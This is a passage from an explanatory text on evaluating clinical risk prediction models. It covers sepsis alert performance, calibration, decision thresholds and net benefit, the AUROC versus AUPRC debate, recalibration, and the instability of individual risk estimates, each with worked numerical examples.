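- Among the 30,902 stays without sepsis, it wrongly flagged 12.4%, or about 3,832.
- It therefore flagged 4,482 stays in all, and 650 ÷ 4,482 is 14.5%.

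Staff would have to check about six patients without sepsis for each one with it. As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, this is because the condition is rare.

### Counting by stay and by prediction

For these Tufts figures, the researchers counted each stay once. For a patient who developed sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay.

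Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the same model prediction by prediction. Starting two hours after admission, they repeated these steps every hour:

1. Take each patient's highest score from the past two hours.
2. Check whether sepsis begins within the next eight hours.
3. Calculate the AUROC and error rates for the patients at that hour.

They then averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

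A hypothetical patient's score reaches 30 on Monday evening, drops to 10, then climbs to 28 early on Wednesday, four hours before sepsis begins. The per-stay method uses only the 28 and records a correct alert. It leaves out Monday's alert, although a nurse may have spent time responding to it. The per-prediction method counts Wednesday's alert as correct and Monday's as wrong, because sepsis did not begin within eight hours of Monday's alert.

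The two methods also compare different patients. Half of the Tufts patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours. In the per-stay analysis, each of these short visits counts as much as a two-week stay, and most are easy to rank below a stay with sepsis because the patient had little time to reach a high score. These patients soon drop out of the hourly analysis. By the second day, the model has to distinguish patients who are about to develop sepsis from others ill enough to still be in hospital.

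Per-stay counting is a flawed guide to daily use because it takes the highest score in the hours before sepsis begins, and nobody on the ward knows in advance when that will be. It also leaves out how many times alerts will interrupt staff.

Per-prediction counting also has limitations. It counts an early alert as false even if the alert would have led a doctor to find the infection. Patients with long stays contribute far more predictions than those who go home quickly. It doesn't show how many sepsis patients received at least one useful warning. Its results also depend heavily on the time limit. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found 69 alerts for each correct one when sepsis had to begin within four hours, 35 when it had to begin within 12 hours, and eight when it could begin at any time during the stay. A hospital choosing patients for a watch list can use the whole-stay figure, but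 a nurse deciding whether to respond immediately needs the four-hour figure.

The Tufts result of 0.62 is unusually low even for per-prediction counting. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit. Both teams tested versions tuned to local patients, which may explain part of the gap. Averaging hour by hour may also explain some of it. Pooling predictions from all hours improves the result of a model that gives everyone higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour removes that advantage. No study has separated the effects of local tuning and hourly averaging.

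### Alert burden and muting

Staff who receive many false alerts may stop responding to them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model's faults.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts, but many of those that remain can still be false. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged about a fifth of all visits. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, more than half of the alerts were false.

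Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts for a set time. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their per-prediction analysis, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Suppose a patient's score passes 25 at 2 a.m. and stays high until sepsis begins at 10:30 a.m. The 2 a.m. alert is half an hour too early to count as correct. The software then sends no more alerts until 10 a.m., through nearly all of the period when an alert would have counted. Tuttle and colleagues think this is common, because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger early alerts that look false.

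Muting doesn't change the underlying scores, so the drop to 0.53 is not evidence that the model ranks patients less well. It shows that the remaining alerts are poorly timed under an eight-hour limit. The silence may have done no harm if a nurse examined the patient at 2 a.m. and kept a close watch, but it could be dangerous if the nurse dismissed the alert. Tufts ran the model silently, so no nurse saw these alerts, and the study can't show which would happen more often. To sort true alerts from false ones, Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse assess flagged patients at the bedside or discussing them in a team meeting.

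### How definitions and clinical suspicion change the result

Dutta and colleagues compared a sepsis model's performance under three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which the hospital group had used to train the model, and 0.85 with the federal surveillance definition. Positive predictive value was highest with Sepsis-3, largely because Sepsis-3 labels more patients as having sepsis. At thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 6.8% under the quality-reporting definition and 5.9% under the surveillance definition.

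The dispute over version 1 also arose partly from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered too imprecise to be meaningful to patients or hospitals.

Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on clinicians having already acted. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan it was 0.80, compared with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues had found there for version 1, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Version 2's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health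 system.

The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but this excluded little because they had already set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotics. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order was a harder test, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The drop may partly reflect a change in the patients compared, since doctors tend to order lactate tests for people they are already worried about.

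None of these studies can show whether the model detects sepsis that clinicians would otherwise miss entirely. Sepsis-3 includes only infections that clinicians suspected, so a correct alert for a missed case would count as a false alarm.

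## Whether the stated probabilities are right and useful for decisions

A doctor can use a ranking to see which patients are at higher risk than others, but not how high the risk is. To decide on treatment, the doctor needs calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event occurs. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's probabilities can become badly wrong without any change in its AUROC. Its example is ADNEX, which estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one, called advanced surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every probability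 by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a 90% risk would become 0.9%. Surgeons who reserve advanced surgery for risks of 10% or more would then not perform it on any of the women, including the 434 who had cancer.

Less extreme errors also change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for treatment under QRISK2, and 206 under NICE Framingham.

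*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models for heart surgery, reports that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The first, mean calibration, compares the average stated risk with the overall event rate. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, a ratio of 1.23, so it underestimated risk on average.

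Weak calibration also requires the right spread. A model can be right on average and still give risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. To check for this, researchers fit an equation to the test data:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds stated by the model

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to 0, patients given a 90% risk really have a 75% risk, and those given 10% really have 25%. The calibration intercept is the value of a when researchers hold b at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means that the stated risks are too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right, but its intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a stated risk of 10% meant a real risk of about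 20%.

Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article describes a model for narrowed coronary arteries that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The calibration slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too extreme, and the intercept was −1.04, so they were also too high overall. The overestimation is surprising because 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, compared with 31% of the patients used to develop the model. A hospital evidently can't tell whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk just by comparing disease rates.

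Moderate calibration requires the stated risk to match the observed rate at every level of risk, and strong calibration requires this for every combination of patient characteristics. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and 20 of them have the event, it meets the moderate standard at that level. But if 50 of the patients smoke and 15 of the events are among them, the observed rate is 30% for smokers and 10% for the rest, so the model is not strongly calibrated.

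Strong calibration would be ideal for a doctor thinking about one patient, but it is practically unachievable. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) recounts the argument that moderate calibration should be the goal instead. However, a moderately calibrated model is not necessarily useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, a model that gave everyone a 5% risk would be moderately calibrated but would not help staff decide whom to treat.

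### Calibration plots and calibration error

A calibration plot shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the event on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The model underestimates risk where the curve is above the diagonal and overestimates it where the curve is below. If the stated risks are too extreme, the curve is too flat, starting above the diagonal on the left and ending below it on the right. The ADNEX curve was almost entirely above the diagonal.

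To draw the plot, researchers either sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. For a precise curve, the 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. For a condition that affects 3% of patients, that means nearly 6,700 patients.

Many papers on machine learning reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated risk and observed rate across the groups, with larger groups counting for more. The result depends on how patients are grouped. Suppose 100 patients have a stated risk of 10%, another 100 have a stated risk of 30%, and 20 patients in each set have the event. If the two sets are separate groups, each is off by 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.10. If they are combined into one group, the average stated risk and the event rate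 are both 20%, so the error is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a group can cancel out.

Smaller groups hide fewer calibration errors, but their event rates are noisier, since a group of five patients can easily have no events by chance. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. When *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of a language model's answers to exam questions, using 20 groups instead of 10 changed the calibration error by up to about 13% of its value.

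A single number also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. Neither does the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check of whether chance could explain the gaps between predicted and observed risks within groups of patients. The test can easily miss serious miscalibration in a small study and can flag a trivial error in a very large one. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated and treat the calibration plot, with its margin of uncertainty, as the main tool.

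### From the costs of error to a decision threshold

Once a probability is right, someone still has to decide how high it must be to justify treatment. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who is ill, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and H the harm of treating a patient who is not. For a patient with probability p, treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the decision threshold t, which gives:

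t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B

Choosing a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. For ADNEX, this implies that advanced surgery on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as needless advanced surgery does harm.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, give a numerical example for colorectal cancer. They score a healthy person left alone at 0, a needless procedure (which can make the colon bleed or tear) at −1, a cancer found early at −11, and a missed cancer at −100. Acting on a real cancer therefore gains 89 points and acting on a false alarm loses 1, so the procedure is worth doing when the probability of cancer is above a threshold of 1 in 90, or about 1.1%.

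Reasonable people can weigh the harms differently. Clinicians from several countries suggested ADNEX thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting three false positives for every two true positives. Van Calster and colleagues advise against choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This common shortcut treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

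Poor calibration undermines this reasoning. In the ADNEX test, a stated risk of 10% meant an actual risk of about 20%, so surgeons using the 10% threshold would have been applying a threshold of about 20%. They would have accepted only about four false positives per true positive while believing they accepted nine.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale by using the threshold as the exchange rate:

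net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. In the 1,000-patient example, the model flagged 40 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 others. At a 10% threshold, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9, or about 0.029. This is as good as finding 29 ill patients per 1,000 with no false positives. The table compares this net benefit with those of treating everyone, treating no one, and using the lower and higher cut-offs from the same example.

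| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 95 | 0.029 |
| Model, lower cut-off | 45 | 190 | 0.024 |
| Model, higher cut-off | 30 | 19 | 0.028 |
| Treat everyone | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving to the lower cut-off finds five more ill patients but also causes 95 more false alarms. That is 19 false alarms for each extra patient found, more than the nine that a 10% threshold allows.

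If only 5 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same model flags 4 of them and about 100 others, and its net benefit is about −0.007. A hospital that accepts nine false alarms per true one, which is a 10% threshold, would do better to switch the model off. Alerts have a positive net benefit only if their positive predictive value is above the threshold, and here that value is 4%. In the silent test at Tufts Medicine, 14.5% of the patients flagged by the sepsis model had sepsis. Counted by patient stay, those alerts have a net benefit of about 0.007 at a 10% threshold, but their net benefit would be negative at 15%.

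A model sometimes has to beat treating everyone, not just treating no one. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX test had cancer, so advanced surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428 at the 10% threshold. ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and had a net benefit of 0.443. Dividing this small difference by the exchange rate of one ninth shows that using the model was worth as much as sparing 13 of every 100 women needless advanced surgery without missing any cancers.

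Because clinicians disagree about the threshold, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is called a decision curve. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so surgeons with quite different views of the harms could all have reason to use it. But the calculation assumes that clinicians act on every flag and that treatment helps as much as the threshold implies.

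### Measures that can favour a worse model

The ADNEX paper was an early version of the guidance in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). The guidance assesses 32 performance measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, a popular measure that averages sensitivity and positive predictive value, meets neither.

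| Purpose of the measure | Meet both criteria | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUROC | Precision-recall area, partial AUROC |
| Calibration | All six, including slope and expected calibration error | None |
| Overall closeness to outcomes | Seven, including the Brier score | Discrimination slope, mean absolute error |
| Correctness at one threshold | None | All 11, including accuracy, sensitivity and F1 |
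| Value for decisions | Net benefit, standardized net benefit, expected cost | None |

A simulation in the early version shows how an improper measure can mislead. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets with known true probabilities for each patient, then compared these with distorted probabilities. At a 10% threshold, the true probabilities classified 41% of patients correctly. One distorted set, which pushed every risk below 50% towards zero and every other risk towards 100%, classified 74% correctly. Yet its net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities. Like the most accurate of the pneumonia rules, the distorted set gained accuracy by failing to flag many ill patients.

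The same thing happened with real patients when the researchers corrected ADNEX's probabilities. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, so a team selecting models by accuracy would have rejected the correction. But the corrected model found about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms. That is roughly eight false alarms per extra cancer, just within the nine that the threshold allows, so net benefit rose very slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

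Expected calibration error meets both criteria, but its value still depends on how the predictions are grouped. Some measures that fail the criteria are still useful as description, and the guidance allows researchers to report sensitivity with specificity, or positive with negative predictive value, for that purpose. It recommends always reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the stated risks that shows patients with and without the event separately.

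### The dispute over AUROC for rare conditions

Many researchers think the AUROC is misleading when a condition is rare, and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. This curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, whereas its AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence.

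Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for using precision-recall plots instead of ROC plots in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In their simulation, a model at one threshold found 500 of 1,000 positive cases. It raised 160 false alarms when there were 1,000 negative cases and 1,600 when there were 10,000. The ROC curve was the same in both tests, but precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from about 76% to 24%.

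*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction*, a 2026 study, tested models that predict from tissue images whether a tumour has high levels of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. At the default threshold, the models found only 7% to 8% of the positive cases, although their AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 made them look marginally usable. Their AUPRC was only 0.41 to 0.45, compared with about 0.21 for guessing.

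*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues against choosing between the two measures by how rare the condition is. It proves that correcting a mistake in the order of two neighbouring patients always improves the AUROC by the same amount, but improves the AUPRC more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. The AUPRC therefore suits a laboratory choosing a few molecules for expensive tests, but not cancer screening, where the worst mistakes are cancers with low scores.

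McDermott and colleagues also found that raising AUPRC can be unfair to groups of patients with fewer cases. They simulated two groups, with the condition affecting 5% of one and 1% of the other, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise overall AUPRC. The adjustments favoured the group with more cases, and in the more realistic version of the experiment, ranking in the other group got worse. Results on real data were mixed where the two groups had similar rates, but the effect grew as the rates moved apart. The researchers found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare conditions, 167 of which cited no source.

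Van Calster and colleagues reject AUPRC for a different reason. It ignores true negatives (healthy people correctly left alone), who matter a great deal in medicine. They also argue that a low AUPRC doesn't prove the AUROC was too high, because the two measure different things.

Saito and Rehmsmeier were right that a model with a high AUROC can still produce an unworkable number of false alarms. But their example is about precision at one threshold, which researchers can report directly. A hospital deciding whether to install a model learns more from the positive predictive value and net benefit at the threshold it plans to use than from the AUROC or AUPRC. For comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, the AUROC seems the better choice, since it doesn't give more weight to mistakes in one part of the ranking. The HER2 models would have looked poor even without the AUPRC,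 because their sensitivity at the default threshold was so low.

### Recalibration and its limits

A hospital can often correct poor calibration without building a new model. The simplest method adds a constant to the log odds, which raises or lowers everyone's stated risk. Logistic recalibration also adjusts the spread of the risks. It estimates a and b in the equation above from local patients and uses the result as the new risk. For ADNEX, this reduced the average gap between the stated risk and the smoothed observed rate from 9.4 percentage points to 1.4. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women.

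The AUROC stayed at 0.91 because logistic recalibration keeps patients in the same order. Recalibration therefore can't fix a model's poor ranking of patients. It also can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing, as in the pneumonia network's predictions for patients with asthma.

Recalibration also needs enough local patients. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) covers both logistic regression and newer networks pretrained on simulated data tables. In one set of stroke patients, 80% of those used to develop the models died or became dependent on others, compared with 55% of those used to test them. The models' predicted risks were off by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Recalibration on 500 local patients cut this error to about 2 points. For sepsis patients, where the event rate was 4.9% in one population and 19%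 in the other, it cut the error from 12 to 14 points to about 3.

Recalibrating on a small sample can make a model's probabilities less accurate. Ebrahim also ran simulations in which every patient's true risk was known. In one, a network developed on 500 patients had an average error of 1.5 points, and recalibrating it on another 100 patients raised the error to 3.5. With an event rate of 10%, those 100 patients would include only about ten events, too few to estimate a correction reliably. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 patients. It is a more flexible method that lets the correction take any shape, as long as a higher score never gets a lower risk.

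Recalibration can also worsen a model that doesn't need it. After Ebrahim developed a model on 3,000 patients, recalibrating it on 500 more from the same population usually made it worse, by up to 1.1 points. But developing a model on 3,000 patients did not guarantee good calibration. At an event rate of 3%, at most half of such models were close to the truth in average risk, intercept and slope. A hospital should therefore check calibration before correcting it, and check again later, because calibration can drift as patients and treatments change.

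A hospital with too few patients for a reliable correction could adjust the treatment threshold instead. Suppose the right threshold is 5% and a patient has a stated risk of 4%. If the model is right, the patient should go untreated. But the model might be off by a few points in either direction, and missing an ill patient is 19 times as harmful as a needless treatment. Rothblum and Yona calculate the threshold that limits the worst loss for a given amount of miscalibration, and in cases like this one it is below 5%. In their tests on predictions of adverse events after brain injury, the more cautious threshold improved net benefit in some realistic situations. The method requires an estimate of how far off the model might be, which a hospital with few patients may also struggle to make.

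## How much one patient's risk estimate can vary

Calibration describes groups of patients, so two models can be perfectly calibrated and still give the same patient very different risk estimates. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, and the table shows how many of them have a heart attack.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 65 or under | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

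Model A uses only the patient's age. It assigns a 30% risk to everyone over 65 and a 10% risk to everyone else. Model B uses only whether the patient has diabetes, and assigns 30% to those who do and 10% to those who don't. Both models' estimates match the observed rates in their groups, and the two models have the same AUROC and the same net benefit. But a 70-year-old without diabetes has a 30% risk under model A and a 10% risk under model B. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 20% would treat this patient if it used model A but not if it used model B.

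A model that used both facts would estimate the risk at 10%. Adding a third fact, such as kidney function, might split those 100 patients again and change the estimate. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, call this the reference class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups with different event rates, so no single number is the patient's own risk. A model can only estimate the rate in one of those groups.

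### Chance and lack of knowledge

If 10 of every 100 patients with the same findings have a heart attack, a developer can't predict which 10 by collecting more records of the same kind. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate itself. A developer who has seen only 20 such patients, two of whom had heart attacks, can't rule out a true rate of 20%, but could with enough data.

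A stated risk of 50% might mean that half of several thousand similar patients had the event, or that the model had almost no information on which to base an estimate, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

The distinction between chance and missing knowledge blurs because it depends on what the hospital records. Using model A, a doctor would attribute the differences between older patients to chance. Diabetes explains some of those differences once the hospital records it, and a new blood test could explain more. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a fixed list of findings.

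Barreñada and colleagues classify epistemic uncertainty by its source. Estimation uncertainty comes from training on a limited number of patients. Model uncertainty comes from the developer's choices, such as the type of model. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals in their patients and measurement methods.

### Measuring instability with the bootstrap

Prediction instability is the variation in one patient's risk estimate when developers retrain a model on other data or from another random start. Ideally, they would collect hundreds of new datasets and train a model on each. They usually have only one dataset, so they imitate the process with a procedure called the bootstrap:

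1. Draw a patient at random from the original data, put that patient back, and repeat until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and more than a third don't appear at all.
2. Build a new model on this dataset, repeating every step of the original work, including any selection of findings.
3. Use the new model to estimate the risk for the patient in question.
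4. Repeat the whole process at least 200 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues applied this to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. About 7% of its patients died within 30 days. The researchers built one logistic regression model on all 40,830 patients and another on a random 500. The 500-patient model gave one patient a 24% risk of death, but the bootstrap interval ran from about 8% to 58%.

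The bootstrap only resamples the patients a developer already has, so it can't reveal a flaw that affects the whole dataset. The pneumonia models would have learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from almost any resample of the same hospital records, so their estimates for asthma patients could have been stable and still unsafe to use.

### One hundred retrainings of the same model

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared logistic regression with neural networks by training each model 100 times and applying every version to the same 10,000 test patients. They measured the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's 100 estimates. They also measured the decision flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether the patient is above the treatment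 threshold. If 73 of the 100 models put a patient below the threshold and 27 put them above it, 1,971 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 40%. The highest possible rate is about 50%.

They began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. Each patient had five findings, three of which affected the risk. The decision threshold was about 53%. When trained on 500 cases, logistic regression classified 73.4% of test patients correctly, and a neural network with two hidden layers classified 73.0% correctly. A hospital comparing the models on accuracy would have little reason to prefer either. The table shows how widely the estimates ranged for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

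| Width of range, in percentage points | Logistic regression | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, new training data each time | 26 | 39 | 49 |
| 500 cases, only the random start changes | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| 5,000 cases, new training data each time | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 5,000 cases, only the random start changes | 0 | 7 | 9 |

With 500 cases and new data each time, the flip rate for these patients was 30% for logistic regression and 40% for the two-layer network. A wide range of estimates doesn't always change the decision. For patients with a true risk of 20% to 30%, the network's estimates spanned 41 points, but few reached the threshold, so the flip rate was only 2%.

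A neural network starts training with random weights and processes the cases in random order, so training it twice on identical data can give different answers. In Miller and Blume's networks trained on 500 cases, this randomness produced a range of 14 points and a flip rate of 6%, while new training data produced a range of 49 points and a flip rate of 40%. Variance grows with the square of the range, so the randomness accounts for something like 8% of the variance. They conclude that randomness alone can cause about as much variation as replacing the whole training set, but their figures don't support that for training sets of this size.

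The claim is closer to the truth with 5,000 cases, where the widths were 9 and 15 points, because extra data reduces the variation from sampling much more than that from the random start. The two widths are closest, at 10.5 and 11.4 points, for a version of logistic regression fitted by a randomised method. Developers can easily avoid that variation because the standard way of fitting logistic regression gives the same answer every time. Still, a difference of 14 points that depends only on a random number is hard to justify to a patient.

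The simulation also suited logistic regression, because Miller and Blume generated the patients' outcomes from a logistic model. If the true pattern had been more complicated, logistic regression might have given stable but wrong estimates.

Miller and Blume also tested the models on real patients, using the GUSTO-I data and a threshold of about 7%. The networks' estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression, though both kinds of model performed similarly overall. This time the widest ranges were among high-risk patients. Most of that variation was far above the threshold, so it rarely changed the decision, but it would still matter to a doctor telling a family how likely a patient is to die. Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar. That seems sensible, but they tested only one clinical dataset.

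### Choices that more data doesn't settle

Barreñada and colleagues studied how much a developer's choices affect the estimated risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining or filling in the data and three hospitals as the source of training patients, which makes 594 combinations. For each of three training set sizes, they trained every combination on 100 different samples, giving 59,400 models per size. The training patients were simulated from real records, but the 100 test patients were real women treated in Leuven, Belgium.

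| Average width of a patient's range | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different samples | 22 points | 4 points |
| All methods, hospitals and samples | 46 points | 39 points |

More data almost eliminated the variation from sampling but barely reduced the remaining variation. With 10,000 training patients, on average, 11% of models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for these tumours. The average AUROC was about 0.93.

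The 39-point figure probably overstates the disagreement among models that a careful hospital would accept. Some of the 59,400 models were badly calibrated for the Leuven patients, and some were worse than using no model, so a local test would have ruled them out. But every model used the same six findings, and letting developers choose different ones would have added variation.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreements in real data, comparing five kinds of model built from the records of 6,087 people with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Doctors commonly use a threshold of 2% for this diagnosis, because missing a clot can be fatal. One patient's estimated risk was 1.1% with ordinary logistic regression, 1.2% with a neural network and 2.8% with ridge regression, a version of logistic regression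 that shrinks the weights. All three models had an AUROC of 0.84. Another patient's estimated risk was 36% with ordinary logistic regression but 3% with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both estimates were above the threshold, and the random forest's poor calibration may explain part of the gap.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a benefit across the population is still enough to justify using a model, even if an equally good one would select different people for treatment. For the 400 imaginary patients, treating everyone and treating no one both have a net benefit of zero at a 20% threshold, while models A and B each have a net benefit of about 0.06. The hospital gains from using either model, though their results differ for half of the patients.

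### Reporting an interval with the risk

Riley and colleagues want models to report an interval around each risk. The CRASH calculator, which predicts outcomes after a brain injury, already reports one. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is high, so the uncertainty may not matter much. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the doctor would have good reason to look for other evidence.

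Intervals also help people decide whether to recommend a model, because they show when its developers had too little data and can reveal unequal performance across groups. Riley and colleagues cite a model that predicts which cancer patients will need urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were less certain for Black patients than for other groups.

Patient groups told Riley and colleagues that they would generally want to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member recalled a consultant giving a relative a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable that number had been. The researchers still advise against showing intervals to every patient, since some would find them confusing or distressing. People can also respond differently to the same interval. An 85-year-old with several illnesses might accept a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval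 from 0.1% to 10%, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests.

Gerds and Kattan, in a textbook on medical risk prediction, argue that intervals around individual risks have limited use because people struggle to interpret them. A patient who hears that 30 of 100 similar people will die already faces uncertainty about being one of the 30. Learning that the number might be as low as 20 or as high as 42 adds a second kind of uncertainty that is harder to grasp. Experiments could test whether clinicians make better decisions when they see an interval.

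The intervals are sometimes fairly narrow. *Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions* used data on 8,355 people with cardiovascular disease. Their median interval was 5.3 points wide, and 17% had one at least 10 points wide. But intervals like these usually assume that the developers chose the right kind of model and that the new patient comes from the same population. Judging by the ovarian tumour results, a narrow interval can leave out most of the uncertainty.

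### An effective number of similar patients

Another way to express uncertainty is to say how many similar patients an estimate is worth. The average outcome of N patients who each have risk p varies from sample to sample, with a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the estimate

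Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 20%, and the estimates from retrained models have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The effective sample size is (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.04², or 100, so the estimate is about as precise as an event rate observed in 100 similar patients. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the effective sample size would be 25.

In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to machine learning models. Ordinary bootstrapping gave misleading results for random forests and neural networks, so they kept each patient's findings and repeatedly generated new outcomes from the fitted model. They trained five kinds of model on the 23,034 US patients in GUSTO-I. The AUROCs on patients from other countries were all 0.82 or 0.83, but the median effective sample size was 2,532 for logistic regression,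 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest. The random forest used default settings, and tuning might have made it more stable. Even with logistic regression, one patient's estimate had an effective sample size of only 12.

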